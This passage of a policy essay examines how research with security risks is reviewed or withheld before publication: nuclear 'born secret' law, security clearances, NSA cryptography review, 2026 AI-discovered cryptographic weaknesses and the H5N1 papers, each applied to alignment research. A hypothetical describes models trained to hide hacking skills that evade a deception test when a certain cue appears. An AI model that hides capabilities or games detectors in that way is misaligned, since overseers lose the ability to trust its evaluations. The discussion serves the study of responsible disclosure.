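The main exception is the "born secret" doctrine for nuclear information. Under the Atomic Energy Act, "restricted data" means all data about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, and certain data about nuclear material and nuclear energy, unless the government has declassified it. The definition applies regardless of who had the idea. In a brief quoted in the New York Law Journal, the government argued that a private author's original work was "classified at birth".

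In February 1979, Howard Morland, a freelance journalist who wrote about energy and nuclear weapons, finished an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. He wrote it for *The Progressive*, a Wisconsin magazine, and said he had taken everything from unclassified sources. The magazine asked the Department of Energy to check the technical details. Officials replied that much of the article was restricted data and offered to help rewrite those parts. The magazine refused, and the government sued the next day.

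In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), a federal district court in Wisconsin ordered the magazine not to publish the technical passages while the case continued. Judge Warren did not think Morland had written a do-it-yourself guide, writing, "One does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement." But some of the concepts were not public, and Morland had shown skill in picking out and combining the relevant facts. The article might give a medium-sized country "a ticket to by-pass blind alleys". The judge recalled that in the late 1930s French physicists had overlooked an elementary step in the nuclear chain reaction, and nobody noticed for about a year.

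He also reasoned that a later court could correct the mistake if he wrongly stopped the article, whereas wrongly allowing it might lead to a nuclear war. He saw no reason why the public needed technical details to debate nuclear policy.

The order did not last long. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, physicists at a government laboratory wrote to a senator listing published sources for the secret. The Department of Energy classified their letter, but seven newspapers printed it. Charles Hansen then described the secret in a letter to a different senator, which a newspaper also printed. The government dropped its case, an appeals court cancelled the order, and *The Progressive* ran the article in November, six months later than planned.

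Judge Warren's remark about blind alleys applies to safety papers, which often list the training methods that did not work. A table of 30 failed attempts to make training more efficient could save a competitor months, even though it contains no method that works. Citizens can debate nuclear weapons without knowing how to build one, but the judge's view that the public could manage without the technical details fits alignment research badly, because other scientists often can't tell whether a safety result is true without the method.

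### Could Congress classify AI research?

Some people want a similar law for AI. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) discuss a scheme that would let agencies classify dangerous AI research even when private scientists produce it. They think the idea is sound, and Scher works at MIRI, which favours strict controls on such research. Even so, they find that no agency has this power today, so Congress would have to grant it. They also find that enforcing the law against an unwilling author would be a prior restraint, a government order that forbids publication in advance.

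US courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional. In 1931 the Supreme Court suggested that a government might stop someone from publishing wartime troop movements, but it treated such cases as very rare. In 1971 it refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. The test from that case is whether publication will surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage to the country or its people.

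The four parts of an alignment finding would fare differently under this test.

- **The claim.** A statement that a popular test fails to detect deception would almost certainly pass into print. Any harm would depend on what several other people did next, and developers need the warning.
- **The evidence.** Test counts are equally safe. A transcript that shows how to make a model attack a power grid is a harder case, and the government might win if the attack still worked.
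- **The method.** To stop someone from publishing a training recipe, the government would have to prove what the resulting model would do, and "immediate" is a demanding word for a model that nobody has trained yet.
- **The artefacts.** Mark and Scher think that the First Amendment probably does not protect model weights, which people do not use to communicate ideas. If they are right, the government could restrict weights without meeting this test at all.

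A broad law would therefore be weakest against the papers that reviewers most need to read. The *Progressive* case is the precedent for something stronger, because Judge Warren accepted that speeding up another country's bomb was an immediate enough harm. But he was a district judge whose reasoning no higher court endorsed, and the case involved a weapon whose effects everyone knew. Mark and Scher wrote in 2025 that AI had yet to demonstrate any comparable destruction. The government could now offer a judge better evidence about AI hacking, but it would still need evidence about the particular paper.

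Prepublication review also faces practical objections. An official list of dangerous training methods would soon be out of date, whereas the physics of the hydrogen bomb changed slowly. White House review and public comment could take about eight months each time an agency revised a major rule, by Mark and Scher's figures, unless Congress exempted it. Mark and Scher also acknowledge that secrecy would be harder to enforce than in nuclear physics, because someone with a leaked training method may need only computers to use it. And a US law could not stop a laboratory abroad from publishing the same result, just as the order against one magazine did not stop seven newspapers.

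Courts might uphold a narrow law covering working instructions for creating specific, proven dangers, but they probably would not uphold one that classified alignment findings from the moment they were made. Such a law would be a bad idea even if courts upheld it, because a researcher who found a mistake in a classified safety method could not safely warn anyone who relied on it.

### A researcher takes a clearance

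The government can restrict a researcher much more easily if it first gets her to sign an agreement. An alignment researcher at an American university has built a test for models that hide their hacking skills. In her trials, it catches 90 of 100 models trained to do so. An expert at an intelligence agency tells her that the test has a serious weakness, but that the reason is classified. She applies for a clearance, signs the forms and learns that the models behave differently when a certain cue appears in their instructions. When she repeats the trials with the cue, the test catches only 35.

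That review is valuable because without it, she might have published a test that gave other groups false confidence. A year later, she writes a 20-page paper on a related test for deception. Whether she has to submit it for review depends partly on what she signed.

| Agreement | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Standard Form 312, for classified information | She must never disclose classified information to anyone without authorisation; the form itself does not make her submit papers |
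| Standard Form 4414, for especially sensitive intelligence | She must submit writing that contains or describes such intelligence, or that she has reason to believe derives from it |
| CIA secrecy agreement | She must submit writing that mentions intelligence or that might be based on classified information |

The agency's own policy may add to these duties, as the Defense Department's does for contractors. The agency gave her access under Form 4414, and she submits the paper because the new test also uses cues.

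If the agency follows the CIA's practice, she cannot show the draft to her co-author in London until reviewers clear it. They send it to a second agency, and after four months they delete two paragraphs about the cue. The paper can still report that the original test is unreliable, but not how to make it fail. The expert's criticism improved her work, but it also led to the deleted material, so other scientists cannot repeat her best experiment or check whether the expert was wrong.

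She may also have trouble with her own ideas. If she had thought of the cue before the briefing, she should have left a dated copy of her notes and draft with the university beforehand. The copy would help her argue that the idea never belonged to the government, though she would still have to go through review. If another group later publishes the same cue, its members can discuss it freely, but she may have to stay silent because agreeing with them could confirm that the agency knew about it.

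She had less restrictive options. The expert could have read her unclassified draft and suggested a few extra trials without explaining why, and she would not have had to sign anything. Or one colleague could have taken the clearance and stayed off related papers, leaving everyone else free to write. The colleague could not have passed on the secret, but could have told the agency which questions the team needed answered. This arrangement would also suit a team with foreign members, since US agencies generally give clearances only to citizens. A clearance is worth the restrictions when an expert knows of a specific flaw that could lead a company to release a dangerous model, but not when the team only wants a general opinion on a draft.

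### When the employer is a company

AI companies usually have a similar arrangement with their researchers, but under different law. The company must approve staff papers before publication, and a confidentiality agreement limits what employees may reveal in conversation or after they leave. The First Amendment restrains the government, not private employers, so the limits in *Marchetti* do not apply.

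| | CIA review | A company's clearance |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds for deletion | The information is classified | Whatever the contract and company policy treat as confidential, including commercial plans |
| Deadline | 30 days as a general rule | Whatever the company chooses |
| Who hears an appeal | The agency, then a court | Usually a more senior manager |
| Possible penalties | Loss of profits, other civil penalties and prosecution | Dismissal or a lawsuit |

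A former CIA officer's right to criticise the agency may be clearer than a former AI researcher's right to criticise their company, although the CIA's penalties are much harsher. Marchetti could say what he liked about the CIA as long as he revealed no secrets. A company can define its secrets in the contract, and may define them broadly enough to include a failed safety test.

Courts do not enforce every such contract. Stevens's dissent in *Snepp* described the test judges apply to agreements that stop former employees from working for competitors. The employer must have a legitimate interest, the restriction must go no further than necessary to protect it, and the public interest must not outweigh the employer's. Stevens wanted to hold the CIA to the same standard, but the majority replied that this body of private law had no bearing on an intelligence agency. It may well help someone who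 leaves an AI company, though few researchers would want to test it in court against an employer with much more money.

Companies could make such disputes rarer by copying the better parts of the government's rules. A clearance policy could require an answer within 30 days, list the permitted grounds for deletion, and make the reviewer record whether each deletion protects the public or the business. An outsider could hear appeals, which would go further than the CIA or the Defense Department does. The confidentiality agreement could also exempt claims of safety failures and the basic evidence for them, so a departing researcher could tell a reviewer that a test does not work while keeping the training recipe secret.

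## Cryptography research, from voluntary review to withheld findings

Few academic cryptographers have signed a government secrecy agreement, so the prepublication rules for intelligence officers do not bind them. In the 1980s, many nevertheless let the US National Security Agency (NSA) read their papers before publication. Cryptographers design codes that keep messages private and prove who sent them, and they test one another's codes by trying to break them. The NSA breaks foreign governments' codes and protects American ones. It feared that open research would prompt other countries to replace codes it could read, or expose weaknesses in codes the United States used. In 2026, AI models began to find such weaknesses, and their developers had to decide how much to publish.

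### The 1977 letter and the Davida order

Wallerstein's *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (1982) traces the dispute to a symposium that the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) planned for 1977. Several speakers were going to present powerful new encryption methods. Joseph Meyer, an IEEE member, warned in a letter that the speakers and the IEEE might be prosecuted under the Arms Export Control Act, because the government treated cryptography with military uses as a munition. Meyer gave only his home address but turned out to work for the NSA. Admiral Bobby Inman, the agency's director, denied that it had tried to suppress the papers and cited a Senate committee's finding that Meyer had acted on his own.

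The symposium went ahead and the government took no action. But according to Pierce's *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* (1984), Stanford's lawyers told a graduate student that the university might not pay for a student's legal defence, though it would pay for a professor's, so the student's adviser gave the talk. In a non-binding internal memorandum in 1978, the Justice Department concluded that the arms regulations were unconstitutional where they stopped private scientists from disclosing their own cryptographic ideas.

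In October 1977 the University of Wisconsin in Milwaukee applied for a patent on an encryption device invented by George Davida, a computer scientist there. Six months later the Patent Office, acting under a different law, told him that he could face a $10,000 fine and two years in prison if he disclosed the device's principles to anyone except federal agents. The office did not tell him why, how long the order would last or whether he could appeal. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for an inexpensive voice scrambler. After protests and wide press coverage, the government lifted the order against Davida in June 1978 and the one against the engineers that October.

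Both orders relied on the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which lets the government keep an invention secret once someone applies to patent it. The Act also provides compensation for the lost use. An alignment team can avoid such an order by not applying for a patent, and a company that treats its training recipe as a trade secret has no reason to apply.

A secrecy order can also come too late to keep research secret. Three Israeli scientists, Uriel Feige, Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir, had already presented their work at conferences when the United States imposed secrecy on their patent application. They had found a way for people to prove their identity by showing that they know a secret without revealing it, which cryptographers call a zero-knowledge proof. Landau recounts in *Zero Knowledge and the Department of Defense* that the government lifted the order after powerful parties, apparently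 including the NSA, intervened.

### The voluntary review system

Inman wanted a law requiring review before publication. In 1980, at his request, the American Council on Education, an association of universities, convened the Public Cryptography Study Group. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. They rejected compulsory review, partly because they had not sought security clearances and could not judge how much secrecy the NSA needed. In 1981 they recommended a trial of voluntary review.

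The NSA would consult technical societies and announce which topics it wanted to see. Authors would send it their papers when they submitted them to journals. The agency would reply promptly with any changes, deletions or delays it wanted, and explain them as far as it could. An author who disagreed could ask for a review by five people, two appointed by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Authors and publishers could ignore the result.

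This was much better for outside review than the CIA's system. Scientists could check a paper for mistakes while the NSA checked it for secrets, and the agency's appointees were a minority on the appeal committee. The NSA disliked the simultaneous review because it worried that a "blockbuster" paper, reporting a radical breakthrough, might reach the public before the agency's staff had understood it.

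Davida, the group's only dissenter, argued that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to real systems. He also feared that a voluntary scheme would be a first step towards a compulsory one, and that the NSA would cite the group's report as evidence that controls were necessary. The Christian Science Monitor's *A 'threat' to free research* reported that an advisory committee to the National Science Foundation, which funded much of the research, also opposed the scheme. Davida's fear of a compulsory scheme gained some support in 1982. According to The MacNeil-Lehrer Report (1982), Inman, by then deputy director of the CIA, twice told scientists that the government might impose restraint if they did not practise it voluntarily.

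The NSA also influenced grants. In 1980 it objected to proposals from Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, two of the inventors of RSA, a widely used encryption method, and offered to discuss funding them itself. The National Science Foundation funded Adleman anyway, but required him to hold back potentially classifiable results for up to 60 days while officials reviewed them. Rivest's university, MIT, refused the same wording and negotiated a different clause. It pointed out that it already sent the NSA its cryptography papers when it sent them to other experts for comment.

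By 1982 the voluntary system had handled about 46 papers, a respectable number when cryptographers were publishing fewer than 100 a year. The NSA had concerns about two of them and resolved those concerns to the satisfaction of everyone involved. Yet Pierce, quoting a history of the NSA, wrote in 1984 that researchers had "all but officially ignored" the system. These accounts may differ partly because MIT routinely submitted everything.

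Accounts of the later years also conflict. In 1989 an NSA spokeswoman said the agency approved about 93 per cent of submissions. The National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) describes the system as still in effect, with few requests for changes and no apparent long-term harm to research. The system seems to have gradually fallen out of use, and it is unclear when it ended.

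In 1989, a request for secrecy backfired. Ralph Merkle of Xerox had written a paper on fast, cheap encryption software and given it to several colleagues for comment. Xerox executives said the NSA had asked them not to publish it, although the agency said it had no record of reviewing the paper. As Markoff reported in *Paper on Codes Is Sent Despite U.S. Objections* (1989), one reviewer objected to the restriction and passed a copy to John Gilmore, a computer consultant, who broke no criminal law by sending it to more than 8,000 computer sites. An AI company that gives reviewers a training recipe also risks a leak, and its confidentiality agreement will deter them less if they think the company is hiding something the public needs.

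Wallerstein doubted that voluntary review would suit other fields. Cryptography had only a few dozen researchers, the NSA understood their work because it used cryptography itself, and dangerous papers were rare. AI has far more researchers. An agency that offered to read every alignment paper would probably need a large staff, and its reviewers would have to judge whether a training method might help a rival company as well as whether it threatened national security.

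### What Anthropic published in July and November

AI models made the old questions about publishing cryptography research urgent again. In 2026 Anthropic published two sets of results in detail, then joined OpenAI in announcing a third with almost no detail.

| | July | November | December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and a weakened form of AES, a common cipher | Lattice problems, the basis of several newer standards | Unnamed cryptography in current use |
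| Who examined the work | Anthropic staff and outside academics; HAWK's designers saw their part early | A proof-checking program, then a panel of cryptographers | The US government, which also briefed a British agency |
| What came out | Two papers, working code for the HAWK attack and a record of the model's reasoning on AES | Four papers and machine-checked proofs | The existence of the weaknesses and advice on replacing old systems |

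A digital signature lets a computer confirm that a message came from the holder of a secret key. HAWK was a candidate in a contest run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) for signatures that could withstand quantum computers. Experts had examined it for two years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how its model Claude Mythos Preview found a better attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000. For HAWK's smallest key size, the work needed to recover a secret key fell from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, about 67 million times fewer. Larger keys remained impractical to attack.

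The second July result concerned AES, which protects a large amount of internet traffic by scrambling data in repeated rounds. Mythos made the best previous attack on a version with seven rounds instead of ten 200 to 800 times faster. The improved attack is still useless in practice, because the attacker would need to get 2¹⁰⁵ messages of their choosing encrypted.

Anyone can check the HAWK result by running the code on a weak enough key and seeing whether it recovers the secret. The AES attack can't be run, so people had to check it by following the argument. The model produced the idea for the AES attack within a week, but two Anthropic researchers, who were not cryptographers, needed nearly a month to become confident in it. Anthropic also consulted academics about both results.

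Anthropic published in full because no working system would have to change. Nobody had deployed HAWK, and NIST holds public contests so that people find such flaws in time. The company still gave the US government and industry partners advance copies, and told HAWK's designers in June. It held back the details of some newer attacks that it had not finished checking. It also asked how researchers should respond if a model broke something already in use.

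The November papers came closer to that situation. On 30 November Anthropic published four papers by an internal Claude model about lattices, which are regular grids of points, usually in hundreds of dimensions. Some lattice problems seem to be hard even for quantum computers, and several of the new "post-quantum" standards depend on them. Three of the papers supported the security of some kinds of lattice system, and the fourth described a quantum attack on certain structured lattices. According to The Record's *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026), the proofs were written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

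Lean can confirm that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but not whether an organisation such as a bank should worry about the result. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, addressed that question in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). It concluded that the attack did not break the main US post-quantum standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The group expected the attack to improve but advised organisations to continue moving to those standards. NIST made its own assessment and said on 3 December that it remained confident in them. Full publication was useful here because outsiders could judge the danger for themselves while organisations were still deciding what to install.

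### What Anthropic and OpenAI withheld in December

On 2 December the NSA told the operators of national security systems to move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. It said AI companies had disclosed "recent discoveries" affecting some cryptography now in use, as PBS News' *Tech companies back U.S. call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026) reported. Three days later, Anthropic (2026) confirmed in a joint statement with OpenAI that the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when.

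The companies said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. They did not name the algorithms, and they withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They also restricted access to the findings and added safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre supplied the main confirmation from outside the United States. Its chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told the Financial Times, "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*). Whitehouse agreed that there was no immediate threat. The NSA had briefed the British agency, and it is unclear whether British mathematicians checked the work themselves or relied on the NSA's account.

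Withholding the methods was reasonable. In July nobody had to replace anything, but the systems affected in December were already in use and take years to replace. Anthropic and OpenAI planned to finish replacing theirs in the first half of 2027, and many organisations will be slower. Publishing an attack in the meantime would have helped attackers much sooner than it helped defenders, who already knew what to install instead.

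### The pause the NSA requested

The New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and confine further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency. Faisal (2026) noted in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* that neither the NSA nor the companies had publicly confirmed or denied the request.

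It is also unclear whether the companies complied. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, Axios, 2026) reports that some of them may not have paused. But *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026), a Reuters reprint, cites two anonymous people who said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all paused. One of them said Anthropic's work had been on hold since October. Anthropic published its lattice papers on 30 November, so either it had finished that research before the pause or the pause did not cover it. The joint statement does not mention a pause.

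The same two people told Reuters that the NSA was considering broader rules, under which people in the AI industry might need government security clearances for sensitive cryptography work and the NSA might see any significant code-breaking result first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. Legal limits on classifying private research would make compulsory rules difficult to impose without a new law.

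Davida warned in 1981 about roughly this kind of system. The voluntary scheme let authors refuse, let journals review papers while the NSA did, and gave people outside the NSA a majority on appeal. No comparable protection appears in reports about the 2026 proposals. A clearance requirement could also exclude many of the best reviewers. A Reuters source said some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own work if the government classified it.

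OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, defended the government's role, calling code-breaking research a "huge national security issue". Altman has a point that a company should not decide alone when to reveal a weakness in everyone's encryption. That is a good reason to consult officials before publication, but a weaker reason to let a code-breaking agency decide alone. The NSA has an interest in keeping some foreign codes breakable, which can conflict with the public's interest in repairing them.

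### Whether to slow the research

Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer who helped invent zero-knowledge proofs, argued against slowing down. Her *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026) called for careful disclosure but warned that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Adversaries may find the same weaknesses while legitimate researchers wait. The security expert Christopher Soghoian made the same point to Reuters: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math."

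VandeHei reported that some intelligence officials had a different worry: they feared China could steal the companies' work and use it to break encryption. Goldwasser's argument does not fully answer this, because stealing a result can be much faster than finding it independently. A company with poor security adds to this risk with every new attack it develops.

A pause reduces that risk only for results the company has not yet found. Existing results stay on the company's servers, where better security would protect them. A pause also gives rivals time to catch up if they are close behind. One of Reuters' sources said Anthropic had lost nearly two months, and that by some estimates China's models were only 90 days behind America's.

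Officials could treat research on old cryptographic systems differently from research on the post-quantum standards replacing them. Organisations already have good reason to replace the old systems, so defenders would gain relatively little from learning another way to attack them. But defenders badly need to know whether the new standards are sound. A sensible restriction would therefore limit work on attacking the old systems to a few secure teams and let researchers keep testing the new standards openly. Similarly, an AI company might restrict work on new ways to make models deceptive while continuing research on how to detect deception.

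### Checking a result without trusting its author

Cryptographers can often check a result without trusting its source, whether that is a rival company, a spy agency or an AI model. They can run the HAWK code, or use Lean to check a proof and then read the theorem to make sure it is the intended claim.

Readers cannot check most alignment evidence this way. Suppose a company reports that its model deceived users in 2 of 1,000 trials. Even with all the transcripts, a reader cannot tell whether the company chose easy trials or whether its scoring missed subtle lies. No program can confirm that the model will stay honest in untested situations the way Lean can confirm that a proof is correct.

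A claim that a model has a fault is easier to verify than a claim that it is safe. If the company finds an instruction that reliably makes the model lie, reviewers can type it in and see whether it does, much as they can run the HAWK attack. They need access to the model but don't have to trust the company's account.

Reviewers can sometimes test a secret method too. Suppose a company claims to have a detector for deceptive models but will not explain how it works. A reviewer could take 20 models, toss a coin for each to decide whether to train it to deceive, and ask the company to label them all. The chance of guessing all 20 correctly is 1 in 2²⁰, about one in a million. A perfect score would be strong evidence that the detector works on models like these, but it would not show that it works on a model that learned to deceive by accident, whose internals may be quite different. The company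 might also have detected a side effect of the reviewer's training rather than the deception.

Cryptography offers another tool for findings that have to wait. A company can run its full report through a hash function, which produces a short string, or fingerprint, and publish only that string. Nobody can realistically reconstruct a long report from its fingerprint. Changing even one word of the report would change the fingerprint, so when the company releases the report, anyone can confirm that it is the original. The company could not quietly remove an embarrassing result in the meantime, although the fingerprint would not show that the result was true.

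### What the public can infer from a bare announcement

Readers could not check the December findings, but they had good reason to believe that some real weakness had been found. Two competing companies reported weaknesses separately, and both brought forward an expensive replacement of their own systems by several years, which companies rarely do for publicity. Matthew Prince, chief executive of Cloudflare, which handles a great deal of web traffic, also said that his company had received a briefing and that the matter was urgent.

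Readers could also narrow down the subject, because the companies had ruled out the post-quantum standards, which suggested that the problem lay in the older methods those standards replace. In Ma's *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (2026), Prince advises organisations to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the two main older methods, could be at risk. This helped defenders decide what to replace first, but it also gave attackers a better idea where to look.

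Outsiders could not tell how serious the weaknesses were. According to VandeHei, the companies had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Faisal reported that the companies had not broken RSA-2048, a common form of RSA. The announcements still caused a sharp fall in the price of bitcoin, which relies on cryptography. Investors had to guess whether to sell, though some who did may have been right.

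Such guesses have gone badly wrong before. In the 1970s the NSA recommended changes to a proposed US encryption standard, and critics suspected it of deliberately weakening the design. According to the National Research Council, shortening the key from 128 bits to 56 weakened the standard considerably. But some of the NSA's other changes seem to have strengthened it against a form of attack not widely known at the time. Without knowing the reasons for the changes, outsiders could not tell which ones helped them.

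A bare announcement about alignment would usually be less useful than the one in December. Suppose a company warns that a common training method can make models deceptive, but withholds the details because they would help someone build such a model. Other developers would have some reason to believe the warning, especially if the company had stopped using the method itself. But they may have no tested replacement for the method and no way to tell whether their own models have the fault, whereas a bank that learns its encryption is weak can install a published standard. The company should at least state which kinds of model it tested and how often the fault appeared, as even a redacted report from an evaluator might. If the company announced only that it had found its model safe, outsiders would learn very little, because it would probably want to say so whether or not it was true.

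## The H5N1 publication dispute

In 2011, two teams of virologists finished papers on how bird flu might start to spread between people. A US advisory board wanted journals to print the conclusions and give the methods only to readers who needed them. Nobody managed to set up that arrangement, and journals had published both papers in full by the end of June 2012.

### What the two teams found

H5N1 is a strain of influenza that devastates bird populations and occasionally infects people. The Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* reports 615 confirmed human cases by February 2013, 364 of them fatal. Nearly all of those infected had caught the virus from poultry. Virologists did not know whether it could evolve to spread easily between people.

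Ron Fouchier at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin-Madison led separate studies of that question, both with funding from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Each team produced a modified virus that could spread through the air between ferrets in separate cages. Virologists often use ferrets as stand-ins for people in influenza research. The experiments showed that H5N1 could become able to spread between mammals, but not how likely this was to happen in nature or how the modified viruses would behave in humans.

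Fouchier announced his result at a conference in September 2011. According to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*, he called it "very bad news" and described the virus as "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". The data were less frightening than his remarks. According to the Congressional Research Service's summary, his virus spread less easily among ferrets than seasonal flu and made them less ill. Kawaoka's virus did not kill the ferrets, and existing vaccines and drugs worked against it.

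### From redaction to full publication

Fouchier had sent his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka had sent his to *Nature*. That autumn the US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts, to read both. The members unanimously recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and any details that would let someone repeat the experiments. In an article included in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013), they explained that they judged the possible harm to be "of unusually high magnitude" and acknowledged that their advice had no precedent in the life sciences.

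The government passed the advice to the authors and editors, who were free to ignore it. It also promised to find a secure way to give the details to people with a legitimate need. In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues agreed to stop such experiments for 60 days to allow time for discussion, and later extended the pause to about a year.

The World Health Organization (WHO) invited 22 people to Geneva that February, including influenza researchers and representatives of countries where H5N1 was circulating. They read the full and redacted versions of both papers under tight security. The group preferred to publish both papers in full on public health grounds, once the safety of the research had been reviewed and there was a plan to explain it to the public. Critics complained that the group included so many influenza virologists that the result was never in doubt.

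The NSABB met again on 29 and 30 March. By then Kawaoka and Fouchier had revised their papers, and members saw unpublished data about the virus in the wild and heard a classified security briefing. The members voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and by 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications. The NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) explains how the two sides differed over Fouchier's paper.

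| Issue | The 12 in favour | The 6 against |
|---|---|---|
| Near-term misuse | Unlikely, because the changes described did not seem to produce a virus that was both highly dangerous and airborne | Possible, because the modified virus seemed to be airborne and as dangerous as the natural one |
| Tracking the virus in the wild | The data might help health officials recognise threatening strains and prepare vaccines | Natural strains might evolve differently, and existing monitoring was too weak to use the data soon |
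| International cooperation | Withholding useful data could damage it | Cooperation was essential, but publication would probably bring little benefit in the near term |

The six accepted Kawaoka's paper because his team had used less virulent strains. The majority also said Fouchier should not add anything that would help someone build a virus that was highly dangerous and spread through the air between mammals.

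One of the six, Michael Osterholm, complained in a leaked letter that NIH officials had designed the March meeting to produce this result. *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012) gives his reasons. It appeared on CIDRAP News, which is published by the centre Osterholm directed. He objected that the experts who told the board how hard the work would be to copy did similar research and would be affected by its decision. Nobody who tracked H5N1 in the field had spoken, although the case for publication depended heavily on the benefit to such people. He also found the security briefing nearly useless.

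Amy Patterson, an NIH official, rejected the charge, saying that Osterholm had misunderstood some of the facts and had not commented on the draft agenda when he had the chance (CIDRAP News, *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB*, 2012). Her reply does not remove the conflict of interest he described. Few people understood the experiments well enough to say how easily someone could copy them, and most of those people worked in the field. AI companies will have the same difficulty finding someone to judge whether a training recipe is dangerous, because the best-qualified people often work for them or their competitors.

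### Why restricted sharing failed

The revised data were only part of the reason for the reversal. Ken Berns, a board member, says in *One Study, Two Paths* that officials "found out they couldn't make redaction work". Another member, Michael Imperiale, recalled that the government first led the board to expect a way to share the details selectively, then told it in March that this was impossible. The members therefore had to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing.

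Sharing the methods only with approved readers would have required someone to decide who qualified, store the methods securely, send them to laboratories around the world and punish anyone who passed them on. Berns recalled that no agency was willing to do this. The Geneva participants raised the same issues and concluded that nobody could set up such a system quickly enough.

**The government could not order a redaction.** Under Reagan's 1985 directive, agencies were to leave fundamental research open or classify it. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation for Dual-Use and Gain-of-Function* calls classification impractical here because the teams had done the work in unclassified laboratories. The National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017) adds that the NIH director, on legal advice, told the board it had no authority to redact manuscripts.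 The plan therefore depended on two authors and two journals agreeing to it voluntarily.

Disclosure law made it risky to keep the withheld methods in a government archive. Under the Freedom of Information Act, a federal agency must release unclassified records it holds when someone requests them, even if someone else owns the information, unless an exemption applies. If NIH had kept the methods on a government server, a journalist could have requested them, and NIH would have needed an exemption to refuse. The Act does not require an agency to collect data that only the researchers hold, so a university or private foundation would have been a safer custodian.

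Both teams lost the fundamental research exclusion from export law when they reluctantly accepted limits on who could read their papers. GBH's *Bird flu studies mired in export control law limbo* (2012) reports that before the March meeting, foreign experts could read the revised papers only under special US and Dutch export licences, and had to return their paper copies. A permanent system would have needed similar permissions for laboratories in many countries.

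**Secrecy put the sharing of virus samples at risk.** Under a 2011 WHO agreement, countries share influenza virus samples and receive some of the benefits of the research in return. Countries such as Indonesia had complained that they got too little for their samples. If American officials had kept the findings from them, some might have stopped sending samples, and virologists would have lost early warning of new strains.

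The Geneva participants pointed out that the teams had used well-known techniques, so a knowledgeable scientist could work out what the authors had removed. Fouchier had discussed the result in public before the board met. The journals' reviewers, the board and the Geneva participants had all read full versions of the papers. The Congressional Research Service warns more generally that scientists exchange early results at seminars and conferences, so restrictions on publication may come too late. It is unclear how far drafts of these two papers had spread beyond the people who assessed them.

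Most of these obstacles arose because officials had to improvise a worldwide system in about three months, for two papers that journals were waiting to print. The US government already ran background checks on scientists who wanted to handle dangerous pathogens, and the Congressional Research Service suggests that a system for sharing sensitive papers could be modelled on those checks. Both sides of the NSABB thought such a system was badly needed. Researchers can avoid much of this trouble by setting one up before they publish, as a protein-design team did in 2025.

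The last obstacle is different, because no amount of preparation would have made a familiar technique hard to guess.

The editors of *Nature*, who had commissioned their own risk assessment, announced that they would never consider removing key details from a paper or limiting them to selected readers, but the editors of *Science* supported an international system for sharing such details with people who need to know them. Because journals' policies differ, an author who wants to restrict part of a paper has to ask about the journal's policy before submitting it.

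### The Dutch export licence

The US government accepted the board's advice on 20 April 2012, and *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May. Fouchier was still waiting for the Dutch government, which regarded sending his revised manuscript to *Science* as an export of sensitive technology and required him to get a licence first. Fouchier explained to reporters that the Dutch authorities had to act before he submitted the paper, because the First Amendment would protect the American journal's right to publish once it had the manuscript.

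Dutch officials were more worried than the NSABB majority. In February the health minister had told parliament that the researchers had shown it was relatively simple to alter the virus while keeping it highly dangerous (Dutch Ministry of Health, Welfare and Sport, *Vogelpestcrisis (Aviaire influenza)*, 2012).

Fouchier and his lawyers replied that the rules exempted "basic scientific research". The Australia Group's export control handbook defines this as work done mainly to learn about fundamental principles and not primarily aimed at a practical goal. This definition was awkward for Fouchier because supporters of publication had emphasised how useful the findings would be for monitoring outbreaks and preparing vaccines, which made the research look less like basic science.

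Under US law, the test would have been whether Fouchier was free to publish. In the Netherlands, his intention to publish did not qualify him for the separate exemption for public information, which covers only what is already public.

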